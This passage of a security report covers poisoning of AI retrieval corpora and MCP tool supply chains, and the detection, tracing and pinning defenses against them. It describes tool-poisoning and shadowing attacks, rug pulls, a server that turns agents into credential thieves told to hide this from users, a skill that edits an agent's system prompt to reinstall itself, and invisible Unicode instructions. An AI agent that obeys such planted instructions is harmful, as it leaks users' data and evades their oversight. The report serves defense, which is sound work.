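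Answering from each passage separately also fails when the right answer depends on two passages together, such as a fee on one page and an exception on another. The size of the resulting loss in accuracy is uncertain. In the *TRIS* experiments, a simplified version of RobustRAG answered only 5% of HotpotQA questions correctly under attack, but 53% in a smaller rerun with the same setting, and Bin Munir and colleagues couldn't explain the difference. Separation does help against *InceptionRAG*, because a model can't combine the attack's two passages if it reads them one at a time.

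Tan, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *PRA-RAG*, avoid the repeated answers by comparing vectors. Their program forms all subsets of *n* passages from the *K* retrieved and represents each subset by a vector. It then finds the smallest region that contains more than half of these vectors and uses the subset at its center. If *ε* passages are poisoned, the method needs the completely clean subsets to form a majority:

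C(*K* − *ε*, *n*) > ½ C(*K*, *n*),

where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*. Ten passages form 45 pairs. With two poisoned passages, 28 pairs are completely clean, which is a majority. With three there are only 21, and the condition fails. A simple vote in which every clean passage contained the answer would tolerate four.

On MS-MARCO, with 20% of the retrieved passages poisoned, the attack success rate was 1% and accuracy was 71%. However, the proof is weaker than RobustRAG's because it only limits how far an attacker can shift the combined vector, and a small shift might still change a telephone number. Tan and colleagues' argument that the selected subset is clean also assumes that clean and poisoned subsets are separated in the vector space. This may not hold for a false page that copies the true one but changes a single digit.

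### Reading signals inside the model

An operator that runs an open-weight model can also examine the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while it reads and writes. Tran and colleagues describe two detectors that do this. RevPRAG looks for activation patterns that distinguish answers based on poisoned passages from normal ones. TaskTracker compares the activations before and after the model reads outside text, and a large change suggests that the text has diverted the model from its task. TaskTracker is better suited to detecting hidden instructions than false facts, because a model that reports a false billing number is still doing its assigned task. Operators of hosted models normally can't use either detector, because the provider doesn't expose the activations.

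TRACE, by Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution*, measures influence instead. For each retrieved passage, it calculates how strongly a small change in each token's vector would affect the probability that the model begins with "Yes, the answer is:". If *x*_i is the vector of token *i* and *y* this opening phrase, the influence of the token is

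‖∇_{x_i} log *P*(*y* | *x*)‖,

the length of the gradient. The program keeps the five most influential tokens in each passage, leaving out punctuation, common words and words from the question, and joins neighboring tokens into phrases. A phrase that recurs in several passages becomes a suspect. The program then repeats the calculation with the suspect phrase in place of the opening phrase, and raises an alarm if the same influential tokens again recur across passages.

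Chen and colleagues tested TRACE only against the *PoisonedRAG* attack, with five poisoned passages per question and five passages retrieved. In a balanced setting, TRACE detected 88% of attacks on average and raised false alarms on 13% of clean questions. A stricter setting reduced false alarms to 8%. Detection took about one second per question on two of the models and nine seconds on a third. For a support assistant that handles 200 clean questions a day, a 13% rate would mean 26 false alarms, too many for a person to investigate but perhaps acceptable if an alarm only triggers a slower check.

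Agreement among clean passages causes some of these false alarms. In 17 cases where at least three clean passages supported the right answer, the false-alarm rate rose to 39%. Such agreement is most likely on the assistant's best-documented subjects, where many pages repeat the same number. TRACE would also normally miss a single poisoned passage, because its balanced setting requires a phrase to recur in four of the five passages. It is therefore most useful when nearly all the passages are poisoned and voting fails, while voting is most useful when too few are poisoned for TRACE to detect.

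### Tracing a wrong answer to its passage

Suppose a customer complains that the assistant gave her a false telephone number. If the program logged the three passages the model received, the company can start by examining them. Deleting them may not end the attack, because any poisoned passages ranked fourth to sixth would replace them.

*Who Taught the Lie?* presents RAGOrigin, a tracing method that takes this into account. It needs only the question, the wrong answer and access to the corpus. It ranks all passages by their similarity to the question and gives them to the model in batches of *k*. After each batch, another model judges whether the answer matches the wrong one. The search stops once half of the batches so far have failed to reproduce the wrong answer. With *k* = 3, if the first two batches reproduce it and the next two don't, the search stops with twelve candidate passages.

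Each candidate *u* then receives three scores. *E*(*u*) is its similarity to the question, *S*(*u*) measures how well a small language model can predict the question from the passage, and *G*(*u*) measures how well it can predict the wrong answer from the passage and the question. The program puts the scores on a common scale and averages them:

*R*(*u*) = (*E*(*u*) + *S*(*u*) + *G*(*u*)) / 3.

Finally, a clustering program divides the candidates into two groups by *R*, so nobody has to set a threshold in advance. The group with the higher average *R* is the suspected poison.

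Zhang and colleagues tested RAGOrigin against 15 attacks, including three designed to defeat it. In the main tests on five question sets, it wrongly flagged at most 3% of the clean candidates and missed at most about 1% of the poisoned ones. After the researchers deleted the passages it flagged, the attacks succeeded at most 1% of the time. Tracing one answer took about two seconds on a machine with eight graphics processors and cost less than a tenth of a cent in model fees. RAGOrigin also worked after the researchers added ten relevant texts per question, which matters because a corpus has often changed by the time someone complains.

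An older method, RAGForensics, asks a language model to judge which passages are responsible. In the same tests, it missed 61% to 80% of the poisoned texts from four attacks on Natural Questions. Zhang and colleagues attribute the misses to instructions in those texts that misled the model. The same problem is likely in any system that uses a model to review suspicious documents.

RAGOrigin always divides the candidate passages into two groups, so it will flag some as suspect even if none are poisoned. The researchers suggest first asking the model the question without any passages. If it gives the same wrong answer, the fault probably lies in the model, and this test recognized 97% of such cases. The test doesn't rule out the possibility that the wrong answer came from an honest page that is out of date. The source record helps here, because a page the billing department wrote three years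 ago calls for a different response from one a new account added last week.

The method also depends on honest complaints. An attacker could report a correct answer as wrong so that the company deletes the page behind it, so Zhang and colleagues recommend that a person confirm each finding. They tested the method on single answers, not conversations or actions. Even their version of *AgentPoison*, an attack originally designed to manipulate agents' actions, only had to make the system refuse to answer. If an agent sent money to the wrong account, the company would first have to establish that a document was at fault rather than a prompt or a tool.

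### True documents chosen to mislead

Documents can mislead without containing anything false. Suppose the corpus holds ten test reports on a supplier's router, five favorable and five critical. The supplier then adds 15 more, all genuine and all favorable. If the reports match customers' questions equally well, about four in five of those the assistant reads will now be favorable, up from half.

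The checks described so far mostly pass these reports. The source is real, the text is accurate, and a consistency filter detects no contradictions. Voting makes matters worse because the favorable reports agree with one another. A tracing program can identify which reports led to a recommendation, but a reviewer who reads them will find no error.

The slant becomes visible only across many questions. Xu and colleagues found that 31 of 64 attack studies examine attacks that seek such broad effects or extract unknown content over many queries. Only 2 of 56 defense studies address attacks of that scope, and both cover defenses that protect confidential information, so neither defense would detect a slanted corpus. They recommend measuring how answers shift across a set of questions.

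With snapshots, the company can run the same hundred questions about routers before and after the update, and count how many retrieved passages come from each source and how often the assistant recommends each product. If one supplier's share jumps from a tenth to a half, someone should find out why. The company can also limit how many passages from one source the model reads per question. That limit would work here only if the source record names the supplier as the contributor, since the reports may come from many laboratories. A person who knows the subject has to judge what a balanced selection would be, because no program can.

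### Removing every copy

Once the company has identified a poisoned document, it should keep one copy as evidence, outside any system the agent can search, and delete the rest. It should delete the original first, because otherwise the next indexing run will add it again. Then it should delete all the document's passages, including overlapping ones, from every index.

Other copies may have no visible connection to the document. Many systems cache recent answers or search results to save time, and a cached answer can repeat the false number after the passage is gone. The company can clear the whole cache, since the program will rebuild it. Old snapshots and backups need a note listing the document's hash, so that nobody restores the document by accident.

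Saved memories are harder to trace because the agent may have reworded the false claim. A search for the original text or its hash won't find a reworded note such as "billing calls go to the new line". The company can find such notes if the program records, for each memory, which passages were in the context when the agent wrote it. It can then review every note from a run that included the poisoned passage, and then every note from later runs that retrieved any of those. The second step is meant to catch follow-on notes like those in the *MemoryDojo* experiments. Without these records, the safest course is to restore the memory to its state before the document arrived and lose any useful notes written since.

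To check the result, the company can repeat the customer's question in several wordings, with the cache turned off, and look at both the retrieved passages and the answer. It should also use the text of the poisoned passage as a search query. Near copies will rank at the top, including any that the attacker added under another title.

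## How a new or updated tool can turn an agent harmful

A poisoned passage has no effect until someone asks a question that retrieves it, but a poisoned tool definition can affect any call, because the program usually includes tool definitions in the context whatever the customer asks. A tool also runs code, often with the user's own permissions, so it can do harm without misleading the model.

### How an agent connects to a tool server

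In MCP, the program that runs the agent is called the host. Securelist gives Claude Desktop and Cursor as examples. To add a server, the user puts an entry in the host's settings. The entry contains either a command that starts a program on the user's computer or the web address of a server that someone else runs.

When the host starts, it runs the command or contacts the address and fetches the tool definitions. If the model requests one of these tools, the host passes the request to the server, which runs its own code and sends back a result.

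When the host refreshes its stored list of tools, the new definitions replace the old ones. The model cannot detect the change because it keeps nothing between calls. Whether a person notices depends on what the host displays.

After the user approves a server, its provider can change the tool definitions or only the code behind them. If the settings entry for a local server doesn't name an exact version, restarting the server can download new code. The provider of a remote server can replace the code at any time, and the user has no copy to compare it with.

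A tool can make an agent harmful in five ways:

| Mechanism | What does the harm | Does the agent have to call the new tool? | Does the attack have to mislead the model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions hidden in a definition | Text that the model reads on every call | No | Yes |
| A definition that alters the use of another tool | A false rule about the other tool | No | Yes |
| Rug pull, a harmful change after approval | New code or a new definition | Usually, if the code changed | Only if the definition changed |
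| Harmful code at start-up | A program with the user's permissions | No | No |
| A harmless tool that completes a dangerous combination | Instructions from outside, carried out with genuine tools | Yes | Yes |

### Instructions in a tool's definition

In tool poisoning, an attacker hides instructions to the model inside a tool definition. Suppose the company with the support assistant connects a parcel tracker. The tracker's definition contains instructions for looking up a parcel and a rule that every email about a refund must also go to an outside address, supposedly for accounting. When a customer asks about a double charge, the assistant doesn't need the tracker. But the rule is still in its context, so it may add the outside address when it uses the company's own email tool to write to the customer about a refund. Researchers call this tool shadowing, because one tool's description changes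 how the agent uses another.

Wang, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *MCPTox*, measured how often such attacks work. They took 353 genuine tools from 45 MCP servers and wrote 1,348 test cases, each pairing an ordinary request with one poisoned tool definition. They put the poisoned definition into the prompt beside the genuine ones and recorded which tool call the model requested. They counted an attack as successful only if the model used a genuine tool for the harmful act. The success rate averaged 36.5% across 20 model settings and was highest, at 72.8%, for OpenAI's o1-mini.

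| What the poisoned definition does | Average attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Changes a detail of an action the user asked for, such as an email's recipient | 46.7% |
| Imitates a common tool, such as a clock, and orders an unrelated action when the user asks for the time | 36.7% |
| Poses as a background check that has to come before some other action | 26.7% |

Wang and colleagues suggest that altered details work best because the tool call still matches what the user wanted. A reviewer who reads only the names of the tools the agent called would also see nothing wrong.

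Models almost never refused. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the highest refusal rate, at under 3%. Most unsuccessful attacks failed because the model ignored the instruction. In 18.9% of the failures, the model called the poisoned tool itself. The researchers didn't count these calls as successes, although a real attacker would control the tool's code, so the definitions misled models more than 36.5% of the time. However, the researchers recorded only what the model requested, and some hosts would have asked the user before carrying it out.

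Wang and colleagues also took malicious instructions from InjecAgent, an older test that plants them in tool results, and put them in tool definitions. With Qwen3-8B in reasoning mode, the moved instructions succeeded 0.1% of the time, compared with 42% for the *MCPTox* cases. A tool result is the newest text in the context, while a definition is one of many that the model received before the request. An instruction in a definition seems to need a believable reason and a condition that makes it apply. An agent that resists injected tool results may therefore still be vulnerable to poisoned definitions.

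The study concludes that more capable models are often more vulnerable. Its evidence is strong for reasoning: turning it on raised the attack success rate from 14% to 42% on Qwen3-8B and from 24% to 59% on Qwen3-32B. The evidence for model size is weaker. With reasoning on, the rate was 27% for the 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, below the 8-billion model's 42%, and 51% for the largest model, below the 32-billion model's 59%.

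### Tests of 2026 models

These models date from 2025 or earlier. *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks* (2026) reports a newer test of 18 models, including GPT-5.5, from 22 to 24 July 2026. The researchers ran the models in 12 frameworks, the software libraries developers use to build agents. Across all the models, 17% to 24% of attacks succeeded in each of five frameworks, including Google ADK and LlamaIndex, compared with 4.6% in a sixth, AG2.

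The choice of model probably matters more than the choice of framework, despite AG2's result. *Weighing the Envelope* (2026) summarizes earlier comparisons that found significant differences between models but not between frameworks. A developer who is considering a switch to AG2 because of its low rate should first check that agents built with it still complete their ordinary tasks, because an agent that makes fewer tool calls also gives attackers fewer chances.

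*WebMCP Tool Surface Poisoning* (2026) compares how older and newer models respond to attacks through WebMCP, which lets a web page offer tools to an agent browsing it. The researchers tried the same attacks on two models from 2024 and on GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and counted how often the agent called the malicious tool. For the five attacks that relied on the wording of a tool's description, the average rate fell from 39% for the older models to 30% for the newer ones. Claude Opus 4.6 never called the malicious tool in three of these attacks but called it in 50% of trials of another. Two attacks that exploited the protocol itself still succeeded 94% and 100% of the time.

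Newer models therefore resist some deceptive descriptions better, though not reliably. Comparing rates across the three studies can't show a trend, because each study used different attacks.

### Tools that turn harmful after approval

A rug pull is a harmful change to a tool the user has already approved. The provider may have planned it from the start, or an attacker may have taken over an honest provider's account.

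The postmark-mcp package let agents send email through the mail service Postmark. According to the security company Koi, a developer copied the code from Postmark's official project and published it under the same name on npm, the main public library of JavaScript packages. Fifteen versions worked as described. Version 1.0.16, released on 17 September 2025, added one line that sent a blind copy of every email to the developer's own server. Agents still received the usual success message. Koi reports no other change in that version, so a hash of the tool definition would probably still have matched.

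Koi took the package's 1,500 weekly downloads, guessed that a fifth were in active use, and estimated that about 300 organizations were affected. ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* reports only 1,643 downloads in total before the package disappeared from npm, so the weekly rate probably didn't stay at 1,500 for long. Koi names no victim, so the theft of emails is plausible but the number of people affected is unknown. The developer deleted the package after Koi contacted him, but copies already installed would have kept working.

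Buying or installing only from a genuine provider would have prevented that case, but a genuine provider's packages can also be compromised. *MemTensor npm and PyPI Packages Compromised in Credential-Stealing Supply Chain Attack* (Zanki, 2026) describes how an attacker altered genuine packages for MemOS, an open-source memory system for agents, so that they installed programs that stole developers' secrets.

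### A change after three calls

An attacker can also build the change into the server so that ordinary use triggers it. Invariant Labs demonstrated the general idea in April 2025 with a harmless-looking tool whose description later changed. The new description caused a trusted WhatsApp tool to send the user's chat history to the attacker.

*Deadbugz* (Fogel, 2026) describes a public attempt at this kind of attack in August 2026. The server offers two tools, one that formats text and one that summarizes it. It counts each client's tool calls and, after three, returns different tool definitions, which instruct the agent to look for passwords and access keys on the user's computer and to hide this from the user. The server also declares that its tool list can change, so that compatible hosts will fetch the new definitions.

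A reviewer who connects to the server, reads the definitions and tries each tool once has made only two calls. Under the July 2026 revision of MCP, tool lists should not vary between connections, but a malicious server can break this rule.

The attacker tried to spread the server through pull requests, which are proposed changes to other people's software projects. One GitHub account sent 23 of them in about 75 minutes on 10 August. Seventeen proposed adding the remote server to a project's agent settings, four pointed to a hidden file on the user's computer, and two asked for a listing in a directory. Fogel reports no victims. When he reviewed the pull requests, maintainers had merged none of them; 19 were closed and four were still open.

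Fogel triggered the change with harmless requests and matched the result to the server's public code, so there is little doubt about how it works. He doesn't report how often agents obeyed the new definitions. The *MCPTox* and 2026 results suggest that some agents would have obeyed them, depending on the model.

### Cloned skills that changed after six days

A skill is an installable package of instructions, often with code, that extends what an agent can do. Unit 42, a security research group, points out that a skill has the same authority as the agent, so a malicious skill can use every file, command and account the agent can.

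Zenity Labs' *Attackers Target Agents via The Skill Supply Chain* reconstructs a campaign that used copies of genuine skills for Paperclip, a popular AI tool. On 2 July 2026, the attacker copied the whole Paperclip project to a GitHub organization with a similar name. By 5 July, the skills were listed on skills.sh, a public registry run by Vercel, with text still identical to the originals. Malicious code was added to another part of the copied project on 6 July. The attacker did not change the skills themselves until 11 July, when they added a setup guide that led agents to download and run a program that stole passwords and keys.

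The skills' main files still described legitimate tasks, with instructions to open the setup guide only when the agent needed to install or start Paperclip. Skill developers often split instructions this way to save context space, so the arrangement didn't look odd. A reviewer who read each main file would have found no harmful command, even after 11 July.

The same attacker published two ordinary Python packages, and other researchers caught one within an hour and the other in under two hours. But the altered skills stayed up for three weeks and appeared on the registry's list of trending skills. Package registries have dealt with malware for years, while skill registries are new and contain mostly prose, which conventional scanners handle badly.

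By 2 August, skills.sh showed over 1.7 million installs for this group of skills. This figure doesn't measure the number of victims, because the registry counts repeated installs by one user and the total combines several skills that refer to one another. When Zenity Labs ran the skills in a sealed test environment, the program collected the bait credentials, but the researchers don't know how many real users had credentials stolen. The Next Web's *Malicious AI ‘skills’ turned agents into credential thieves, at scale* notes that Zenity sells security products for agents, which gives it a reason to stress the danger. The dated copies of the files are still good evidence for the sequence of events.

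Vercel and GitHub removed the skills within 12 hours of the report, but users have to remove installed copies themselves. Zenity (2026) describes another malicious skill that made removal harder. It included instructions for the agent to edit its own system prompt so that the agent would reinstall the skill if somebody deleted it. Anyone who removes a malicious skill should therefore also check the agent's system prompt and instruction files.

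### Code that runs when the server starts

A local MCP server is a program, so it can run harmful code as soon as the host starts it. This can happen even if the model never chooses any of the server's tools and the tool definitions contain nothing suspicious.

On 26 November 2026, the security company Apiiro reported two such servers on GitHub. They posed as tools for the cryptocurrency exchanges Lighter and Aster, according to The Hacker News' *Fake MCP Servers on GitHub Target Claude and Cursor Users* (2026). A user had to copy one from GitHub and add it to an agent's settings. In a test on Windows, the server fetched an encrypted program about 18 seconds after it started. The agent had not yet called a tool, so a prompt asking the user to approve each tool call would have come too late to stop the download.

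The malware stole data and watched the clipboard. When the user copied a cryptocurrency address, the malware replaced it with one of the attackers' 23 addresses, so that the user's next payment would go to them. Those addresses had received about $49,900 since February. The money makes real victims likely, but Apiiro published no victim count, and the payments can't all be attributed to the two servers. ThreatRoundup's *Fake MCP Servers on GitHub Rob You* (2026) reports 36 live repositories in the whole operation, and an earlier campaign had spread the same malware by another method.

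The attackers also worked to make the projects look popular. Apiiro judged that 1,222 of the 1,319 accounts that had starred, copied or posted on the repositories it measured were probably fake. One of the operation's repositories came first in 18 of 54 GitHub searches that a developer might make.

Other attackers have used different methods to get a new server installed. One gave a package a name close to that of the official GitHub server. On installation, the package sent details of the user's computer to an outside server, according to OSV's *MAL-2026-5479* (2026). Straiker describes a group that built a network of fake accounts, then submitted an altered copy of a server for the Oura health ring to genuine MCP registries. Island's *AgentBaiting* (2026) counted more than 800 malicious repositories disguised as skills or MCP servers, in a wave that peaked in April 2026.

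Sometimes malware or the agent itself adds the server, rather than a user. *SANDWORM_MODE* (Raj, 2026) analyzes malicious npm packages that, once installed, registered a malicious MCP server in coding assistants such as Cursor. An operator who reviews every server employees request would not see a request for this one. *AI coding agents are installing MCP servers that will never be patched* (Zorz, 2026) reports that coding agents install servers they learned about in training, even though the servers' developers have since abandoned them and left serious flaws unfixed.

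### A harmless tool that completes a dangerous combination

In the remaining mechanism, a new tool supplies whichever ingredient of a data leak was missing, even if the tool isn't malicious. The billing lookup did this by giving the support assistant private data. A new tool can also supply the missing way to send data out. Suppose the company had started with a version of the assistant that could only answer in a chat window.

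| Tools connected | Private data | Outsiders' text | A way to send data out | Worst likely result of a planted instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search of old support tickets | No | Yes | No | The customer gets a false answer |
| The same, plus a billing lookup limited to the customer who is logged in | Yes | Yes | No | The customer gets a false answer about her own bill |
| The same, plus a tool that sends email to any address | Yes | Yes | Yes | The customer's billing record goes to the attacker |

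In the last row's example, an attacker submits a support ticket that contains an instruction, and the company later adds the ticket to its searchable collection. Weeks afterward, another customer asks about a double charge. The assistant looks up her billing record and searches for similar tickets, which brings the attacker's instruction into the same context as her record. Before the company added the email tool, the assistant could reply only to her, but now it can send her record to an address named in the attacker's ticket.

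A review of the email tool alone would find nothing wrong, as with the billing lookup, so the company has to review it together with the tools already connected. An agent with *a* tools that return private data, *b* that return outsiders' text and *c* that can send data out has *a* × *b* × *c* dangerous combinations. With four, five and three of these tools, respectively, it has 60, and one more sending tool adds another 20.

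Nobody can review every combination by hand in a large system, but the company can often make one ingredient safe for all of them. If the email tool accepts only the address in the customer's own account, the planted instruction can't send her record to a stranger. The company also has to look for less obvious ways for data to leave. If the chat window automatically loads images from web addresses in the assistant's replies, an address can carry data to an attacker's server. In that case, the middle row of the table is already dangerous.

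A single server may bring all three ingredients. GitHub's own MCP server could read public comments, read private projects and publish text, so connecting it alone was enough to expose an agent to attack. Willison, a software developer who writes about AI security, describes a demonstration in which an attacker posted instructions in an issue, a kind of public comment, on a user's public project. When the user asked an agent to look at the project's issues, the agent followed the instructions and published the names of the user's private projects in a public pull request.

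### How often servers change

The incidents show that providers can turn tools harmful after approval, but not how often tools change. In *Same Name, Different Server*, Kraishan (2026) examined the entire public MCP registry as of August 2026. The registry listed 21,643 servers with 72,606 versions in total. Kraishan compared each version with the next for 8,900 servers that had more than one.

| Change between versions | Share of the 8,900 servers |
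|---|---|
| Any change to the description, packages or addresses | 51.1% |
| A silent change, in which the meaning or destination changed but the identifiers stayed the same | 40.6% |
| The server's address moved to a different host | 4.2% (370 servers) |

The 40.6% of servers with silent changes includes every server whose description was rewritten, even to correct a typo. 36.4% of the servers changed their description, which is about nine out of ten of those with silent changes. This description is the registry's short summary of the whole server, not the tool definitions that the model reads. The registry doesn't store tool definitions, so nobody can use it to find out how many of them changed.

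Kraishan calls most of the 370 moves to another host "surely routine migrations". For example, a developer may test a server from a home computer and later pay for proper hosting. A separate survey by the security company OX, covered in The Hacker News' *Welcome to the Jungle* (2026), found public servers that ran through consumer tunnels, services that make a program on a private computer reachable from the internet. But a takeover would look the same in the registry as a routine move, and the protocol doesn't notify users who have already installed the server that its address has changed. OX also found servers at expired domain names. Anyone who registers such a name can run their own server there, and the census wouldn't show this because the listed address stays the same.

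Of the servers that changed, half first changed on the day of their first release. Kraishan concludes that a typical review at installation describes a server that has already changed. That conclusion is too strong, because someone who installs a server a month after its release reviews the later version. Most of these early changes are probably developers' fixes to a release they have just published.

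He also searched for security flaws in the code of the 14,353 servers whose source he could fetch. The search flagged a serious flaw in 11.1% of them, or about 7.6% after he corrected for false alarms. By far the most common flaw was accepting network connections without properly checking who was connecting. Popular servers were only slightly less likely to have a serious flaw, while servers with silent changes had about three times the odds of being flagged for one. Kraishan thinks this is because careless developers tend both to make silent changes and to leave flaws in their code. If so, frequent silent changes would be a useful warning sign but not a cause of the flaws.

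### Why the census found no poisoned definitions

Kraishan found no overt tool poisoning in those 14,353 servers. If the search could recognize every case, the true rate would be below 0.027%, or about four servers in a collection of that size. The incidents don't contradict this result, because the census would have missed each of them for a different reason.

| Case | How it spread | Where the harmful part was | Why the census could miss it |
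|---|---|---|---|
| postmark-mcp | npm, in 2025 | One line of email code | The definition was ordinary, and the package was gone before the census |
| Deadbugz | Pull requests on GitHub | Definitions sent after three calls | Nothing indicates that the registry listed it |
| Cloned Paperclip skills | skills.sh | A setup guide | Skills are not MCP servers |
| Fake exchange tools | Copies from GitHub | An encrypted program fetched at start-up | The attack didn't use poisoned definitions |

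The search for poisoning also covered only part of the 14,353. To check for it, the scanner had to extract the tool definitions from the source code, and it managed this for only 4,238 of the 13,051 repositories. Finding no poisoning in those 4,238 is consistent with a rate of up to 0.09%. A remote server can also send definitions that are not in its published code.

The scanner looked for instructions that override earlier ones, conceal actions from the user, order the agent to read password files, or use certain emphatic tags. A plain rule that redirects refund emails would seem to fit none of these patterns, although altering details like this was the most successful kind of attack in *MCPTox*. Attacks can also succeed without emphatic wording. Wang and colleagues found that adding it raised the average success rate by only 2 to 3 percentage points, and on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one version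 cut the success rate for altered details from 48% to 6%. Kraishan acknowledges that disguised instructions would escape the scanner. He checked it against 414 hand-labeled results, but none was a case of tool poisoning, so its detection rate for that attack is unknown.

Other surveys found much higher rates by asking broader questions. VirusTotal's *What 17,845 GitHub Repos Taught Us About Malicious MCP Servers* (2025), which audited whole programs and not only definitions, flagged nearly 8% of servers as potentially malicious but warned that bad programming can look like bad intentions. On ClawHub, a marketplace for skills, Koi's researchers judged 341 of 2,857 skills malicious, according to Tech Newsday's *Researcher uncovers large-scale malware campaign hidden in AI bot marketplace* (February 2026). One campaign accounted for 335 of them. A single attacker can raise the share of malicious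 entries in a small marketplace from almost nothing to 12%, so an operator can't assume that a low rate in one registry applies to another or will last.

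## Checking tools before and after approval

A registry's low rate of malicious tools may not last, so an operator has to check the tools it uses. It can check a tool's definition, code and responses. The definition is always available because every server has to send it. The operator can examine the code only if the server runs on the operator's machines or the provider publishes the source. It can check the responses of any tool it can call without causing harm.

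### Pinning the definition

Hash pinning works for tool definitions much as it does for prompt templates. When someone approves a tool, the host records a hash of its definition and recomputes it each time it fetches the tool list. If the hashes differ, the host withholds the tool from the model and shows the new text to a person for approval, ideally with the changes marked.

The hash has to cover everything the model may read, including the description and default value of each parameter. Otherwise, the provider of the parcel tracker could leave the main description alone and put its rule about refund emails in the description of the parcel-number field. Before hashing, the host should put the fields in a fixed order, because the same definition can arrive with its fields in a different order. But it shouldn't clean up the text itself. If it removed invisible characters first, for example,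 an attacker could add some later without changing the hash.

The host also has to pin the list of tools. A server that offered two tools at approval can offer three the next day, and the hashes of the first two will still match. A tool's name alone isn't enough to identify it. According to Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), names should be unique within a server, but two servers may each offer a tool called "search". The recorded approval should include the server's address or package, so that another server can't reuse an approved name and description.

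A company with many agents can do all this in one place. *MCP has tightened its authentication rules four times* (Dhamsania, 2026) reports that Microsoft's guidance for its Azure cloud service recommends keeping pinned definitions in a central registry that raises an alert when one changes. A gateway between the agents and the servers can then apply the same check whichever host an employee uses.

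### What MCP requires when a definition changes

Under the current MCP specification, a server that supports change notices should send one when its tool list changes. Since July 2026, only clients that have asked for these notices receive them, according to Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026). The specification doesn't require the client to compare the new definitions with the old ones or to ask for the user's consent again. A host that refreshes its list promptly may therefore give the model a poisoned definition sooner than one that ignores the notices.

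A company can test whether a server breaks the rule against varying its tool list between connections, as the Deadbugz server would. The company fetches the list from two clients, one of which has already used the tools many times, and compares the results. A list may still change over time. It may also differ according to the permissions of the account that requests it, so the company needs a separate pinned list for each set of permissions.

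The protocol is stricter about installation. Under separate client requirements, a client that offers one-click installation of local servers must show the user the full, exact command before running it. Model Context Protocol lists Visual Studio Code and Cursor among the programs with such consent windows. A careful user can see from the command which package it installs, but not which definitions the server will send later.

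The host determines whether the user has to approve a changed tool definition. Schneider's *Why MCP security is different* cites a 2025 finding by Elastic Security Labs that most MCP clients did not prompt users for approval again after a change. Some may have improved since, so a company should test its own hosts by changing a harmless tool's description and checking whether they prompt for approval.

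### Text that the reviewer can't see

Asking for approval helps only if the person sees the same text as the model. Rashidi's *Unicode TAG-Block Concealment of Tool-Metadata Payloads in the Model Context Protocol* (July 2026) shows how the two can differ. Unicode, the standard that gives every character a number, includes a block of tag characters that most programs don't display, even as empty boxes. In those programs, a reviewer can't see an instruction written in these characters, but the host passes it to the model with the rest of the tool's definition.

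Rashidi built a malicious server that used eight attack techniques and a client that recorded what it received. The techniques hid instructions in descriptions, input formats and error messages, copied the names of trusted tools, or changed a definition after approval. All eight got the attacker's text to the point where a host would add it to the context. A simple keyword filter missed four, and only the invisible text escaped both the filter and a reviewer. None of the eight triggered a new approval. Rashidi got the same results with three Python server libraries, which suggests that the gap is in the protocol rather than in one library.

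The experiment shows what the protocol allows, but not how many hosts are exposed. Rashidi simulated the reviewer's view by removing invisible characters. He didn't test the approval windows of commercial products or measure whether models follow the hidden text. A company can check its own host with a harmless test tool whose description contains a few invisible characters.

Rashidi recommends that approval windows either show a placeholder for each character they can't display or reject the definition. Rejection is simpler, because a tool definition rarely needs such characters. Pinning doesn't help if the hidden text was there from the start, since the host would record the hash of the poisoned definition. If an attacker adds the text later, the hash does change, but the reviewer may see two versions that look identical and dismiss the warning as an error. The window that compares versions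 therefore needs placeholders too.

The other three techniques that passed the keyword filter used ordinary, visible text. One set a default value that turned off a test-running program's safety restrictions. A reviewer could have noticed this in the tool's full definition, but not in a window showing only its name and main description.

### Pinned servers that fetched new code

Checking that a tool's definition still matches the approved one does not detect changes to the code behind it, and in postmark-mcp probably only the code changed. Tests by the network-security company Corelight show that the obvious precaution for a local server, naming an exact version in the host's settings, is often not enough.

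Zorz (2026), in *Your pinned MCP server may not be as pinned as you think*, reports that a server in Corelight's lab ran with 15 different sets of dependencies (the other packages a program needs) over five weeks, although it was set to run one fixed release. Of the server's 69 packages, 23 changed versions, including a cryptography library and the MCP software development kit. Nobody had edited the server's settings, and its own version number stayed the same.

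This happened because the launcher did not use the project's lock file, which lists every package with its exact version and hash. A package usually lists its direct dependencies as ranges, such as any version from 2.0 up to 3.0, and those dependencies have dependencies of their own. When the launcher rebuilt the server's environment, it looked up suitable versions again in the public Python registry.

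Frequent rebuilding raises the chance of installing a hijacked release, which may be available for only minutes or hours. Corelight found 19 builds of the same release in the launcher's cache, about one every two days. If an attacker takes over one dependency and the bad release stays up for three hours, the chance that a rebuild falls within those hours is about 3/48, or 6%. Most of the server's 162 starts in one week reused a cached build. If every start had fetched fresh packages, about three would have fallen within those three hours on average.

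Corelight also reviewed 35 MCP servers from two vendor catalogs and its own lab. For 23 of them, the recommended installation fetches dependencies from a public registry, either at every launch or whenever someone installs the server or builds an image of it. This can have serious consequences because the servers often hold administrators' credentials. In one week, the servers on the workstation in Corelight's lab connected over 1,600 times to 11 management systems, including the firewall.

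Full dependency locking closes this gap. The company installs the server once from a lock file with hashes, turns off update checks and starts the installed copy directly. OtterSec's *How to survive supply-chain attacks* likewise explains that, for JavaScript packages, fixing a version in the project's settings stops that package from updating, while the "npm ci" command installs the versions in the lock file. Corelight locked five servers this way and started them 457 times over two weeks. Each server's installed packages still matched the list from the day of installation.

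However, locked code gets old. When Corelight locked one community server, 40 of its packages were older than the versions the launcher would have fetched that day, including some that mattered for security. James Lagermann, who led the tests, has a nightly check for known flaws on the servers he maintains and updates them the next morning if necessary. A company that can't manage this could create a new lock file every few weeks and accept only releases that are at least several days old, except for urgent security fixes. The delay would avoid many hijacked releases, because others often discover them within hours.

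A lock file covers only what the company installs. The fake exchange tools downloaded their malware after they started, so a lock file for the server would not have listed it. A company also can't lock the code on a remote server, because the provider decides which code runs.

### How often scanners disagree

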